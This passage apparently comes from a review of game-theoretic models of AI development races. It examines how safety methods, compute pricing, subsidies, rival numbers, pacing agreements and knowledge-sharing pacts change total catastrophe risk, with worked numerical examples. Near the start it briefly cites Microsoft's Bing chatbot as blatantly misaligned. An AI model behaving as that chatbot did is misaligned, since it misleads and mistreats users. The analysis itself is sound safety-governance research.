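Rivals may therefore be most likely to give up safety gains for speed when the gains come from the methods that safety researchers value most, the ones that will still work on much stronger systems. But methods that work only on today's systems can add to the false sense of security that Guest and colleagues warn about, by making a temporarily low risk look permanent. Their example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which the company could apparently have made less blatantly misaligned with existing techniques. They suggest it may have been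 good that it didn't, since the episode made more people aware of the problem without doing much harm.

### Helping only one rival

A safety method may reach one rival before the other. Modeling Cooperation reports that improving only the leader's safety can reduce risk, and the two-rival example shows a small effect in the same direction. If both rivals start with S = 6 and L = 0.5, and S then rises to 12 for only one, that rival speeds up from 1 to about 1.7 while the other barely changes, and survival rises from 72% to 73%. If the leader's S were 60 and there were no ceiling, survival would be 84%. Once the leader is far ahead, it has less to gain from going even faster, and the other rival has little chance of catching up.

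If the leader then shares the safety method with the laggard, both go at speed 2 and survival drops back to 72%, so sharing slightly increases the danger. This result depends on the leader being able to speed up in response. Modeling Cooperation finds that helping the laggard can reduce risk when the leader is already at its top speed, presumably because the leader can't go any faster.

### When a safety method makes the race more dangerous

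The offset can also exceed 100% when both rivals get the method. Modeling Cooperation calls this plausible in the model but highly unlikely in practice, because it requires the restrictive assumptions that the safety improvement scales to all levels of performance and that a particular mathematical formula determines who wins.

The result in the two-rival example depends heavily on the formula for the chance of winning. Suppose this chance depends on the gap between the two speeds instead of their ratio, so that rival 1 wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(x1 − x2))), with L = 0.5 and the ceiling of 2 unchanged. When the rivals are level, a small increase in speed raises a rival's expected reward at a rate of about 17% per unit, however fast both are going. At S = 5, the same increase lowers survival at a rate of 20% per unit, so both choose the lowest speed. At S = 8, it lowers survival at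 a rate of only 12.5% per unit, so each tries to get ahead of the other until both reach the ceiling.

| Safety work (S) | Speed of each, ratio contest | Survival, ratio contest | Speed of each, gap contest | Survival, gap contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 72% | 0 | 100% |
| 8 | 1.3 | 72% | 2 | 61% |
| 12 | 2 | 72% | 2 | 72% |
| 20 | 2 | 82% | 2 | 82% |
| 40 | 2 | 90% | 2 | 90% |

In the gap contest, safety work first prompts rivals to race and then gradually makes the race safer. In the ratio contest, rivals never hold back completely, because even a tiny speed beats a rival that is standing still. Extra speed also gains them less and less as both accelerate, so they settle at a moderate speed.

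A gap contest is a plausible assumption. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, use one for races between states because they think the size of a lead matters. The other assumption, that a method works as well on the most dangerous systems as on modest ones, is harder to meet, and Trammell expects the benefit to shrink near the ceiling. Modeling Cooperation's view that a net rise in risk is unlikely therefore seems reasonable for most single methods, but it is a judgement about which assumptions are realistic, and nobody has measured either of them in a real race.

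The fall from 100% to 61% resembles the dangerous valley that Guest and colleagues describe, except that here the rivals also leave themselves worse off. Each rival's expected payoff is 0.75 at S = 5 but 0.45 at S = 8.

Guest and colleagues add that a developer could enter the valley without knowing it, because nobody can be sure how well an alignment technique works. The valley can also appear before deployment, when a developer decides whether to start or continue training a system that might be dangerous even in the laboratory. Regulators, other researchers and the public can contribute to the problem too, because they may object less to a system once it seems safer.

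Their remedies mostly limit what developers may do or change what they stand to gain. A regulator could refuse to license systems riskier than society will accept. Governments could restrict access to very large computing clusters, and companies could protect their models from theft, so that fewer actors could push everyone into the valley. Under a "Windfall Clause", developers would give away profits above some very high level. A smaller prize might help, as the ratio contest illustrates. If winning were worth 0.75 instead of 1, with losing still worth 0.5, survival below the ceiling would rise from 72% to 82%. Rivals would not cancel this gain by speeding up, because a smaller prize gives them less reason to speed.

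### How decisive the race is

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the rest of that model but let luck affect who wins. A number m measures how decisive the race is. At m = 0, performance doesn't affect who wins, and as m grows, even a tiny lead becomes certain to win, as in the earlier model. They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to change the result.

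They use the first atomic bomb as an illustration. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so extra effort might easily have achieved nothing. Scientists in the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was possible. The United States greatly increased its spending, and the project later went ahead with the Trinity test despite the fear that it might ignite the atmosphere. Wartime urgency also grew in those years, so the case fits the theory but does not isolate the effect of decisiveness.

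A more decisive race can be much more dangerous without increasing the share of each safety improvement that rivals offset. If each rival's chance of winning in the ratio contest depends on the square of its speed, survival at L = 0.5 falls from 72% to 51%, but it is still the same for every S below the ceiling.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also vary who can cause the disaster. In their basic model, only the winner deploys the technology. If the loser also runs dangerous tests, each state benefits less from its own precautions and takes fewer. Risk then climbs quickly even at low enmity, especially when the race is decisive.

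Their results on information are less pessimistic than those of Armstrong and colleagues. States compete less if they learn that they are far apart in capability, but cut safety sharply if they learn that they are close. In one set of simulations with high enmity, revealing every state's capabilities is safer than letting each state know only its own when m is below about 6, and more dangerous when m is higher.

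### Cheaper computing power

A government or a cloud provider might try to make AI safer by changing the price of computing power. Jensen and colleagues model developers who buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. Each developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. Its chance of avoiding a disaster rises with the computing power it devotes to safety, but may fall as its performance increases, because more capable systems can be harder to make safe.

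Safety grows with the computing used for it raised to the power α, and performance grows with the computing used for it raised to the power β. A third number, θ, measures how strongly higher performance reduces safety. If a developer multiplies both amounts of computing by c, its odds of safety change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, doubling both amounts improves the odds of safety by 19% when θ is 0.5 but worsens them by 29% when θ is 2.

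Jensen and colleagues find that for identical developers, more expensive computing makes the race safer only if θ is greater than α/β. This result holds whether every developer or only the winner can cause a disaster. Cheaper computing makes the race safer only if safety can keep up with the extra performance that developers buy. Developers can divert cheaper computing to performance, much as they can divert the benefit of better safety methods.

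Subsidising one developer can make disaster less likely or more likely, depending on the size of the subsidy. A large enough subsidy reduces the risk to any desired level, because competitors can no longer keep up and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. This assumes that performance matters only for winning. A smaller subsidy may increase the risk. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain-language summary of the paper, explains that a small lead can be especially bad because the laggard may give up safety to catch up. In the ratio contest above, however, even a small lead in safety slightly reduces the risk, so small leads are not harmful in every race.

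When higher performance makes safety much harder to achieve, a modest subsidy does less harm if it goes to the more productive developer than to the less productive one, because it relieves the pressure on the more productive developer. Jensen and colleagues find that helping the less productive developer is better if θ is low and every developer can cause a disaster.

Subsidising the developer that worries more about safety isn't always better than subsidising its competitor. It is better if only the winner can cause a disaster, and the more worried developer thinks safety is hard to achieve while its competitor thinks it is very easy. When their beliefs are closer, or when every developer can cause a disaster, subsidising the competitor may be better. A careless competitor may take more risks to catch up with a subsidised rival, which a careful one is less willing to do.

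Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by solving the model for many sets of numbers, but did not prove them in general. They also studied unconditional subsidies. The summary suggests that a discount for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better, because developers that neglected safety would lose it.

### The number of rivals

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that share a fixed pool of resources and race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, firms shift resources from safety to speed as more of them enter, and this shift raises the risk of catastrophe from AGI.

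When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a firm that stayed out would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well compete and hope to win.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the same critical number. With few firms, according to UChicago Harris, extra resources may make development safer because firms have room to spend on safety as well as capability. A subsidy that reduces risk among a few firms could therefore increase it in a crowded market.

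The number of rivals has the opposite effect in Polborn's earlier paper, where two is usually the most dangerous number. With the same figures as before, the risk is 6.7% with two players and 4.5% with five. Extra players make each player less likely to win by being slightly more reckless, and they don't add to the danger directly because only the most reckless choice counts. In the ratio contest, every rival adds its own danger, and survival at L = 0.5 falls from 72% with two rivals to 61% with three and 51% with five. These figures are the same for every S below the ceiling, so adding rivals makes that race more dangerous without changing the offset.

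Whether competition makes firms hurry depends on the kind of race. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models firms that choose when to deploy. It finds that firms may release a system too early when moving first brings an advantage, but may also wait too long to learn from their rivals' experience.

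## Theory: two states that can wait or deploy early

In the one-shot models, rivals choose how fast to go only once. States racing for a new military technology can also wait until they understand it better, and *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford and colleagues, models this option. It addresses risk compensation more directly than any other formal work on races, because one of its main results is that making a technology safer can raise the total risk of a shared disaster. The paper is a working draft dated November 2022 and labeled "preliminary", and no journal version seems to have followed.

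### The choice in each round

Two states compete for a decisive military or political advantage. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and each can see the other's level. In every round, a state either waits or deploys, which means building a version of the technology and trying to gain the advantage with it. For example, it might mass-produce a new kind of autonomous drone swarm and threaten its rival. At the end of the round, each state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up a level, whether or not it deployed.

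A state can only deploy versions at or below its own knowledge level, which is its capability ceiling. Full deployment means deploying at the ceiling, and partial deployment means deploying one level below it. A state at level 2 can deploy fully, or it can deploy a level-1 version, which is weaker but which it understands better. A state at level 1 can only deploy fully or wait.

An attempt can win the race, cause a disaster or fail harmlessly. More capable versions are more likely to win. The risk of disaster is lower when a state deploys a version further below the level it has reached, because states have had the least time to test their newest versions. A level-1 version is therefore more dangerous if a state at level 1 deploys it than if a state at level 2 does.

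If both states deploy, the one with the more capable version acts first, and the other gets a turn only if that attempt fails harmlessly. If the versions are equally capable, the order is random. A state at level 3, which is complete mastery, can't fail or cause a disaster, so the race ends safely as soon as either state reaches it.

The winner's payoff is 0 and the loser's is −e, where e is enmity. A disaster gives both states −1. Enmity lies between 0 and 1, so each state would rather lose than suffer the disaster. Stafford and colleagues have in mind leaders who would accept a rival's dominance to avoid a nuclear war that would destroy both countries.

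Waiting is safe but gives the rival a chance to win. Suppose both states are at level 2 and both wait for mastery. Each is equally likely to win, so each expects −e/2. One of them could instead deploy the weaker version, which has a probability p of settling the race, by victory or disaster, and a probability d of disaster. Deploying avoids the expected loss of e/2 with probability p but adds an expected loss of d from disaster, so the state deploys if pe/2 is greater than d. With p at 50% and d at 5%, it deploys when enmity is above 0.2. Below that level, both states can wait for mastery and the total risk is zero, as long as full deployment is also too dangerous to be worthwhile.

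### When a safer technology makes the race more dangerous

Stafford and colleagues work through an example in which one state starts at level 2 and the other at level 1. Partial deployment has a 5% chance of disaster, a 45% chance of winning and a 50% chance of failing harmlessly. A level-2 version fails harmlessly only 5% of the time. Each state has a 25% chance of moving up a level after each round, and enmity is 0.3. Only the risk of full deployment varies, and it changes what the states do:

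- Above about 20%, neither state ever deploys fully. Both wait while one is behind, and both deploy the weaker version if the laggard catches up.
- Between about 17% and 20%, they deploy fully only if they are tied. Until then, the leader deploys the weaker version and the laggard waits.
- Below about 17%, both always deploy fully.

The total risk in this table is the net risk of the race. The percentages follow from the paper's parameters.

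| Risk of full deployment | Full deployment at enmity 0.3 | Total risk, enmity 0.3 | Total risk, enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | never | 3.7% | 8.1% |
| 25% | never | 3.7% | 26.7% |
| 18% | only if tied | 9.4% | 19.3% |
| 15% | always | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| 10% | always | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| 6% | always | 6.4% | 6.4% |

Suppose enmity is 0.3 and a new method cuts the risk of full deployment from 25% to 15%. The total risk rises from 3.7% to 16%. Neither state was deploying fully before, so the method would have had no effect if both had kept behaving the same way. The change in their behavior more than offsets the method's benefit, but the offset can't be given as a meaningful percentage because the benefit without that change was zero. A further cut from 15% to 10% lowers the total risk from 16% to 10.7%, because both states are already at their ceilings.

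In this example, even a very large improvement, to 6%, leaves the total risk at 6.4%, well above the original 3.7%. Full deployment would have to become safer than partial deployment is now to bring the total back to 3.7%.

The calculation for tied states shows why they switch so suddenly. If both deploy the weaker version, each round has a 7.5% chance of disaster: 5% from the first attempt and 2.5% from the second, which happens only half the time. Over the whole race, the chance of disaster is 8.7%. Each state also has a 45.6% chance of losing, so its expected payoff is −0.087 − 0.456 × 0.3, or about −0.22.

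A state that switches to full deployment acts first and nearly always either wins the race or causes a disaster. Its expected payoff is the negative of the risk of full deployment, minus about 0.014 for the rare cases in which the attempt fails harmlessly. Switching is therefore worthwhile when that risk is below about 21%, close to the paper's figure of about 20%. The other state then has the same reason to switch. At a 15% risk, both end up with an expected payoff of about −0.28, so the improvement has made them worse off by their own standards.

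The change also affects what happens before the states are tied. Above the upper threshold, the leader knows that the laggard would deploy only the weaker version if it caught up, so the leader is willing to wait for mastery. The laggard has a 43% chance of catching up before the leader reaches mastery, so the total risk is 43% of 8.7%, or 3.7%. Once both states would deploy fully in a tie, the leader has more to fear from the laggard catching up and starts deploying the weaker version to end the race early.

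Proposition 1 in the paper gives the general result for tied states. If partial deployment is safe enough and the weaker version's chance of failing harmlessly is in a middle range, there is a threshold for the risk of full deployment. Below the threshold, making full deployment safer lowers the total risk. At or above it, the total risk is constant and lower than just below the threshold. Stafford and colleagues prove this for tied states and find by computation that it also holds when one state is ahead, over a wide range of parameters.

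### Why safety improvements can help hostile rivals more

When enmity is 0.6, losing is twice as bad as at the lower enmity, and both states accept more risk. They always deploy fully when the risk of full deployment is below about 31%, and when tied they do so until that risk passes about 34%. The highest total risk is about 33%, up from about 18% at the lower enmity.

The paper finds that reducing enmity never raises the total risk, yet safety improvements are more likely to help when enmity is high. The table shows how both can be true. When the risk of full deployment is 25%, the hostile states already deploy fully and face a total risk of 26.7%, while the less hostile states hold back and face 3.7%. Cutting the risk of full deployment to 15% brings the total risk to 16% for both pairs. This is an improvement for the hostile states, which were already deploying fully, but it raises the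 risk for the less hostile states because they stop holding back.

Whether an improvement helps depends as much on where it starts and ends relative to the thresholds as on enmity. A cut from 40% to 25% makes no difference at enmity 0.3, because the states hold back at both levels. At enmity 0.6, the same cut removes the hostile states' restraint and raises their total risk from 8.1% to 26.7%.

The thresholds also affect the value of better relations. When full deployment carries a 25% risk, lowering enmity from 0.6 to 0.3 cuts the total risk by 23 percentage points. The same reduction has no effect when full deployment carries a 15% risk, because the states deploy fully at either level of enmity. Enmity would have to fall to about 0.2 before both states could wait for mastery and avoid the risk entirely.

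### The capable laggard

A close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. A laggard that expects to lose may deploy the only version it has, at the full risk. If it catches up, it can deploy an equally strong version at the lower, partial risk. Whether a laggard takes the full risk depends on how much it fears losing and whether its inferior technology gives it a real chance of winning.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* explores this with a second set of figures, in which full deployment has an 11% risk, partial deployment has a 1% risk and progress is slow. If a level-1 version settles the race 14% of the time, deploying gives the laggard an 11% chance of disaster and only a 3% chance of winning. At enmity 0.9 it still deploys, because losing is nearly as bad as disaster and the leader will very probably win otherwise. The total risk is about 41%, compared with 7% if the two states are tied.

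At enmity 0.5 the laggard waits, and the total risk is about 7% whether or not it has caught up. But if a safety method cut the risk of full deployment from 11% to 7%, the danger would no longer deter the laggard from deploying early, and the total risk would rise to about 27%.

Catching up can also make the race more dangerous. In the first example, with enmity at 0.3 and a 25% risk from full deployment, neither state deploys while one is behind, but both deploy the weaker version once they are tied. This raises the total risk from 3.7% to 8.7%. Proposition 2 generalizes the result. If full deployment is moderately risky, partial deployment is fairly safe, and progress is either slow or fast enough, a tie is safer than a gap only when enmity and the laggard's chance of settling the race are both high.

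Leaders may respond to a dangerous laggard by taking more risk, since a quick win would stop the laggard from causing a disaster. Other countries might make the race safer by helping the laggard catch up or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues suggest it may be better to build institutions that reduce enmity, or to use rewards and penalties to dissuade both sides.

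Later work also suggests that laggards take risks. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models whether states race or pause, and the laggard in its model is tempted to cut corners to close the gap. In the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, falling behind led people to choose unsafe development.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The sharp jumps in total risk occur because states in the model can choose among only three versions of the technology, each much more dangerous than the last. Real technology can have many versions in between, so a small safety improvement might lead states to deploy something only slightly more capable. The backfire doesn't depend on these steps, since it also occurs in Trammell's model, where capability varies smoothly. But the rise from 3.7% to 16% is not a reliable estimate of its size.

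The promise of complete mastery gives states a strong reason to wait, perhaps stronger than any AI developers have. Stafford and colleagues therefore test a version of the model in which deploying at the limit of one's knowledge is as dangerous at level 3 as at lower levels. Total risk still rises and then falls as full deployment becomes riskier, so safety improvements can still backfire. In the model, states also learn at the same rate whether or not they deploy. If they learned mainly by using the technology, waiting would be less attractive, and there might be less restraint for safety improvements to erode.

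The results also depend on what each state expects of the other. A race can have more than one equilibrium, and Stafford and colleagues always report the least risky one. For two tied states with enmity at 0.3 and a 25% risk from full deployment, the total risk is 8.7% if each expects the other to hold back. But full deployment by both is also an equilibrium, with a total risk of 26%, because a state that held back alone would almost always see its rival win or cause a disaster before it got a turn. This second equilibrium resembles the reckless one in Polborn's model.

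These expectations can determine whether a safety method raises or lowers total risk. If the method cuts the risk of full deployment to 15%, the total risk for the tied states becomes about 16%, whether or not they trusted each other to hold back. That is a large increase for states that did and a large reduction for states that didn't.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a model around the more pessimistic expectation. Each player compares deploying first with letting its rival deploy first. A catastrophe would hurt both players equally whichever one deployed first, so the harm cancels out of the comparison. If the winner takes everything, a player deploys once the prize is worth I/π, where I is the cost of deployment and π is the chance that the system is safe. The size of the catastrophe doesn't appear in this formula, so a worse catastrophe doesn't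 deter either player.

If the chance of safety, π, rises from 50% to 80% in Tan's formula, the prize needed to justify deployment falls from 2I to 1.25I. Tan leaves the best time to deploy for later research, so the model doesn't show how much of the safety gain is lost.

Tan's cancellation result holds only because players never compare deploying with both waiting. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, both states may reach mastery by waiting, so the danger of deploying early restrains them. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, likewise find that high risk rules out perpetual racing between two firms that choose how fast to advance. Tan's assumption fits a race in which each side is sure the other is about to deploy, but it poorly describes rivals that can still see each other holding back.

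In Stafford and colleagues' model, research is free and moves at a fixed pace. If staying in the race were very expensive, a state might deploy early just to stop paying. Stafford and colleagues expect this to be rare, because states can't easily shift a large share of their resources into research and usually have other ways to protect themselves. Their reasoning seems weaker for companies, which may run out of money.

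The model covers only disasters that are worse than defeat. Leaders who thought losing was just as bad would have little restraint to lose.

Propositions 1 and 2 still hold in an extension where only the state that deploys the technology bears the harm from a disaster. The paper's example is the American military's rapid move to jet aircraft around the Second World War, when accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people. In this extension, states have no reason to rush in order to prevent a rival's disaster, but they still want to win.

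These results also hold with more than two states. In a three-state race, one leader with two laggards is safest when enmity is low or the laggards' technology is weak. A three-way tie is safest when enmity is high and that technology is effective. In between, two leaders and one laggard can be safest.

### What to do with a new safety method

Stafford and colleagues suggest that it may sometimes be better to delay sharing safety results until the research can substantially reduce a technology's danger. They do not argue that researchers should stop making dangerous technologies safer. Their example is fully autonomous weapons. Major powers have held back from fielding them for fear of horrific mistakes, and a partial advance in safety might persuade governments to deploy them while serious risks remain.

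If rivals are already deploying everything they can, delaying a safety improvement deprives them of something that could reduce the danger immediately. A researcher deciding whether to delay would need to know which side of the threshold the rivals were on, and the model includes no practical way to measure that.

Stafford and colleagues, like Trammell, suggest making a less powerful version safer. This helps the tied states in the first example. With enmity at 0.3 and a 25% risk from full deployment, cutting the risk from partial deployment from 5% to 2% lowers their total risk from 8.7% to 3.5%.

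The same advice can backfire when one state is ahead, because a safer, weaker version may replace waiting rather than a more dangerous version. When the weaker version carries a 5% risk, the leader only just prefers waiting to deploying it. If that risk falls to 4%, the leader starts deploying it and the total risk rises from 3.7% to 6.5%. If it falls to 2%, the total risk falls to 3.2%. It would have fallen to 1.5% if the leader had kept waiting, so the leader's switch to deploying offsets about 78% of the reduction.

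### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

A leader can also make its help conditional on the laggard's restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary draft, models such a bargain between two states. Each can pay for AI research, which sometimes yields a discovery and sometimes causes a failure that hurts both. Each discovery brings an immediate benefit and has a small chance of being transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race and gives the winner a lasting advantage.

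Under the pact, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one with the laggard, which keeps the gap between the two states constant. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, the pact ends permanently and both go back to pursuing their own interests, which often means racing. While the pact holds, the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gains knowledge without doing research. Fewer failures occur because only the leader experiments, and it shares only what it has already tested.

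The size of the gap determines whether either side will break the pact. In one of the paper's examples, the pact works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the laggard has a good enough chance of winning that it prefers to race. With a gap of three or more, the leader is so likely to win anyway that it stops sharing. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It appears when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep researching. If those discoveries are worth less, a large gap prevents a race because the laggard accepts a deal or gives up.

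Higher stakes can make cooperation easier. In the same example, a state that loses the race suffers a loss per period four times the cost of research. If that loss falls to the cost of research, the pact fails at every gap. The laggard would accept it, but the leader no longer fears a race enough to share anything.

Paying the laggard to stop can fail where sharing knowledge with it would work. Without shared knowledge, the laggard falls further behind until it is no longer a threat and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it starts racing before it falls too far behind. The leader can foresee that too, so the deal fails from the start. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard able to return to the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep to the deal. In other cases, payments work and sharing doesn't.

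Neither side needs perfect information for a pact to hold. In one extension, the laggard can do research in secret, but it may still prefer to comply if transformative AI is far away or failures would do serious damage. In another, the leader can hide its discoveries, so it agrees to hand one over at fixed intervals. This pact can last for some time, but it may collapse even if the leader is honest. If the leader has made no discoveries for a while, it may have nothing left to share, and the laggard can't tell whether it is unlucky or cheating.

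The paper is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries agreed not to pursue nuclear weapons in return for a promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager argue that this promise was essential to winning their agreement. The evidence on whether such bargains prevent proliferation is mixed. Stafford and Trager cite studies finding that countries that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to pursue weapons, but one of those studies also finds that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely.

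The pact model can't measure risk compensation, because its states never choose between a safer system and a more capable one. But it suggests a way to limit the problem in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. There, a state that receives a safety method can respond by deploying something more dangerous. Under a pact, it would lose access to future knowledge if it did so. The pact restrains only the state receiving the knowledge, so the leader remains free to push ahead.

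The newer *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that both agree to pause advances in AI capabilities while they continue safety research. The agreement becomes harder to sustain as the countries become more alike, because each has less time to respond if the other secretly moves ahead. In the paper's illustrative example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a paused leader, but only 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader. Deterring the follower from cheating then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

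Safety research strengthens restraint in this setting. If both countries commit to matching amounts of it and can verify that the other is doing its share, continuing the pause becomes more valuable and breaking it less tempting. In the example, this extends the period in which cooperation is possible from 18.9 to 25.5 months.

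## Theory: when rivals slow down together

The states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* show restraint by waiting. AI companies can instead keep developing, but only as fast as safety work can keep up, which people in the industry call pacing. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for it in September 2026. The obvious objection is that a company that slows down loses ground to its rivals. That same month, Fudenberg and Koh published a model of whether two profit-seeking firms would pace themselves without a government forcing them to.

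### A safety threshold that keeps rising

In the model, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed rate g. Since g is below 1, the capability of a firm at full speed grows faster than the threshold.

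No disaster can happen while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, both firms face the same risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A pause doesn't remove this risk immediately, because existing systems stay dangerous until safety catches up.

Each unit of capability a firm adds raises its profit by *a*, and each unit its rival adds lowers that profit by *b*. Since *a* is larger than *b*, both firms earn more when they advance together.

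The simplest case has a constant hazard, h, anywhere above the threshold. Suppose the firms start level and exactly on it. If both keep pace with the threshold, their profits grow at a rate of g(a − b) and they are never in danger. If both race, their profits grow at a − b, but the hazard reduces what they can expect to collect, just as a higher discount rate would. With a discount rate of r, and measured in units of current profit, pacing is worth 1/(r − g(a − b)) and racing is worth 1/(r − (a − b) + h). Pacing is worth at least as much when

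h ≥ (1 − g)(a − b).

The right-hand side is the extra growth that the firms get by racing. The discount rate drops out.

### Faster safety progress and lower hazard

Let a − b be 0.1 and the discount rate 0.12. The cutoff is the lowest hazard at which pacing is worth as much as racing.

| Safety progress (g) | Hazard (h) | Cutoff | Value of pacing | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 10.0 | 14.3 |
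| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 16.7 | 14.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 16.7 | 20.0 |

When safety research speeds up from 0.2 to 0.6, pacing becomes the better choice. But if a new method then cuts the hazard from 0.05 to 0.03, racing becomes the better choice again. The firms were in no danger while they paced, but racing at the lower hazard gives them a 26% chance of disaster within ten periods. If they had been racing all along, the same method would have cut that chance from 39% to 26%.

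Both changes improve safety, but they affect the firms' choice in opposite ways. Faster progress raises the speed at which the firms can develop without danger. Pacing firms use all of that increase to go faster, and the risk stays at zero. A lower hazard makes it less dangerous to be above the threshold, so firms have less reason to stay below it. A method that lowers the hazard is an extreme scaling safety improvement, since it works equally well however far the firms have gone.

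Real research would probably both lower the hazard and raise g. If the method that cut the hazard to 0.03 also raised g to 0.7, the cutoff would fall to 0.03, and pacing and racing would be worth the same.

Hazard might also grow as firms get further ahead of safety. Faster safety progress then makes racing less dangerous, because racing firms don't get as far above the threshold, but it also reduces the extra growth they gain by racing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the second effect is larger if the hazard doesn't rise at an increasing rate, so faster safety progress still favours pacing. But they find that if the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to firms' lead over safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as firms can.

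### What each firm expects of the other

When both firms slow down, each loses some growth but also avoids some of the harm from its rival's growth. A firm that slows down against a rival that always races loses growth without avoiding that harm, so slowing down alone is worthwhile only if the hazard is above (1 − g)a, which is higher than the first cutoff.

Suppose a is 0.15 and b is 0.05, with g at 0.6. The theorem then gives three ranges of hazard:

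- Below 0.04, permanent racing is an equilibrium, and firms that start level on the threshold won't keep pace with it for good.
- From 0.04 to 0.06, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above 0.06, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not.

In the middle range, both firms are better off if both pace, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone. A method that cuts the hazard from 0.07 to 0.05 would make a race between these firms possible but not inevitable. The net risk would then depend on what each firm expected the other to do, as it does for the tied states in *Safety Not Guaranteed*.

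These ranges assume that firms react only to their current positions. If they can also react to past behaviour, each can threaten to race forever once the other breaks away. If the hazard is low enough to make this threat credible, the threat sustains pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as racing. But Fudenberg and Koh also construct an equilibrium in which the firms cooperate unsafely. The firms take turns racing into danger, one waiting while the other races, and both earn more than they would by pacing.

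The starting point also matters. With a hazard of 0.05, firms that are level with each other and already past the threshold would stop and wait only if safety could catch up within about 1.5 periods at g = 0.6, or 4.8 periods at g = 0.8; otherwise they would keep racing. Firms in the model can see the threshold exactly, but nobody knows whether today's AI systems are above such a threshold, or by how much. A firm that overestimated the threshold could pace itself carefully and still be in danger. Safety also advances in the model at no cost to either firm. If the firms had to pay for it, each would have some reason to let the other pay.

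### Hidden progress

AI companies use new systems internally before they release them, so a rival may not notice at once that a competitor has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a system and deploying it. Rivals see a system only when it is deployed, and it affects profits and risk only from then on. A firm that abandons a joint slowdown can therefore race unnoticed for the length of the lag, and it keeps the lead it has built even if its rival then races too.

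A longer lag therefore makes cheating more attractive. Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is below the first cutoff, and can survive any lag if the hazard is above the second. Between the two, pacing is possible only if the lag is short enough. With the figures above and a hazard of 0.05, the longest workable lag is about 10.8 periods. If a safety method cuts the hazard to 0.045, pacing is still worth more than racing, but the longest workable lag drops to about 4.6 periods. A small safety improvement could therefore end pacing between secretive firms but not between open ones.

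Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through an outside evaluator who works inside the company. Pacing is then possible but not guaranteed, because racing is always an equilibrium in this version of the model as well.

### When the first deployment ends the race

Pacing works in that model because a firm can respond if its rival pulls ahead. Tan's two states can't respond, because the first deployment decides the outcome. In the winner-takes-all case described earlier, however bad a catastrophe would be, each state deploys once the prize reaches I/π, the cost of deployment divided by the chance that the system is safe.

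A state that compared deploying with nobody deploying would wait for a larger prize, at least (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where D is the harm a catastrophe does to each state. With I = 1, D = 10 and π = 50%, the threshold is 12 instead of 2. If the prize is between the two thresholds, a state deploys even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody did, because it thinks its rival will deploy if it doesn't. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens it by raising the upper threshold and leaving the lower one unchanged.

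A safety method that makes a catastrophe less likely can speed up even players whom catastrophe doesn't deter. The winner is more likely to collect the prize, so a smaller prize is enough to make them speed up. A method that only makes a catastrophe less severe can't speed them up.

An invented example illustrates the size of this effect. Suppose deployment costs 1, the prize starts at zero and grows by 1 each period, and the chance of safety rises with research time t as in Tan's formula, π = 1 − exp(−λt). If the learning rate λ is 0.5, the players deploy after 1.73 periods at a 42% risk. If λ doubles, they deploy after 1.35 periods at a 26% risk. If they had still waited 1.73 periods, the risk would have been 18%, so the earlier deployment offsets about a third of the gain. The offset can't reach 100% while the prize keeps growing, because deploying earlier means a smaller prize, and the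 players accept that only if the chance of safety is higher.

The result is worse if the prize has stopped growing. At a constant prize of 1.5, rivals don't deploy when the chance of safety is 50%. When that chance rises to 80%, they deploy, and the risk goes from zero to 20%.

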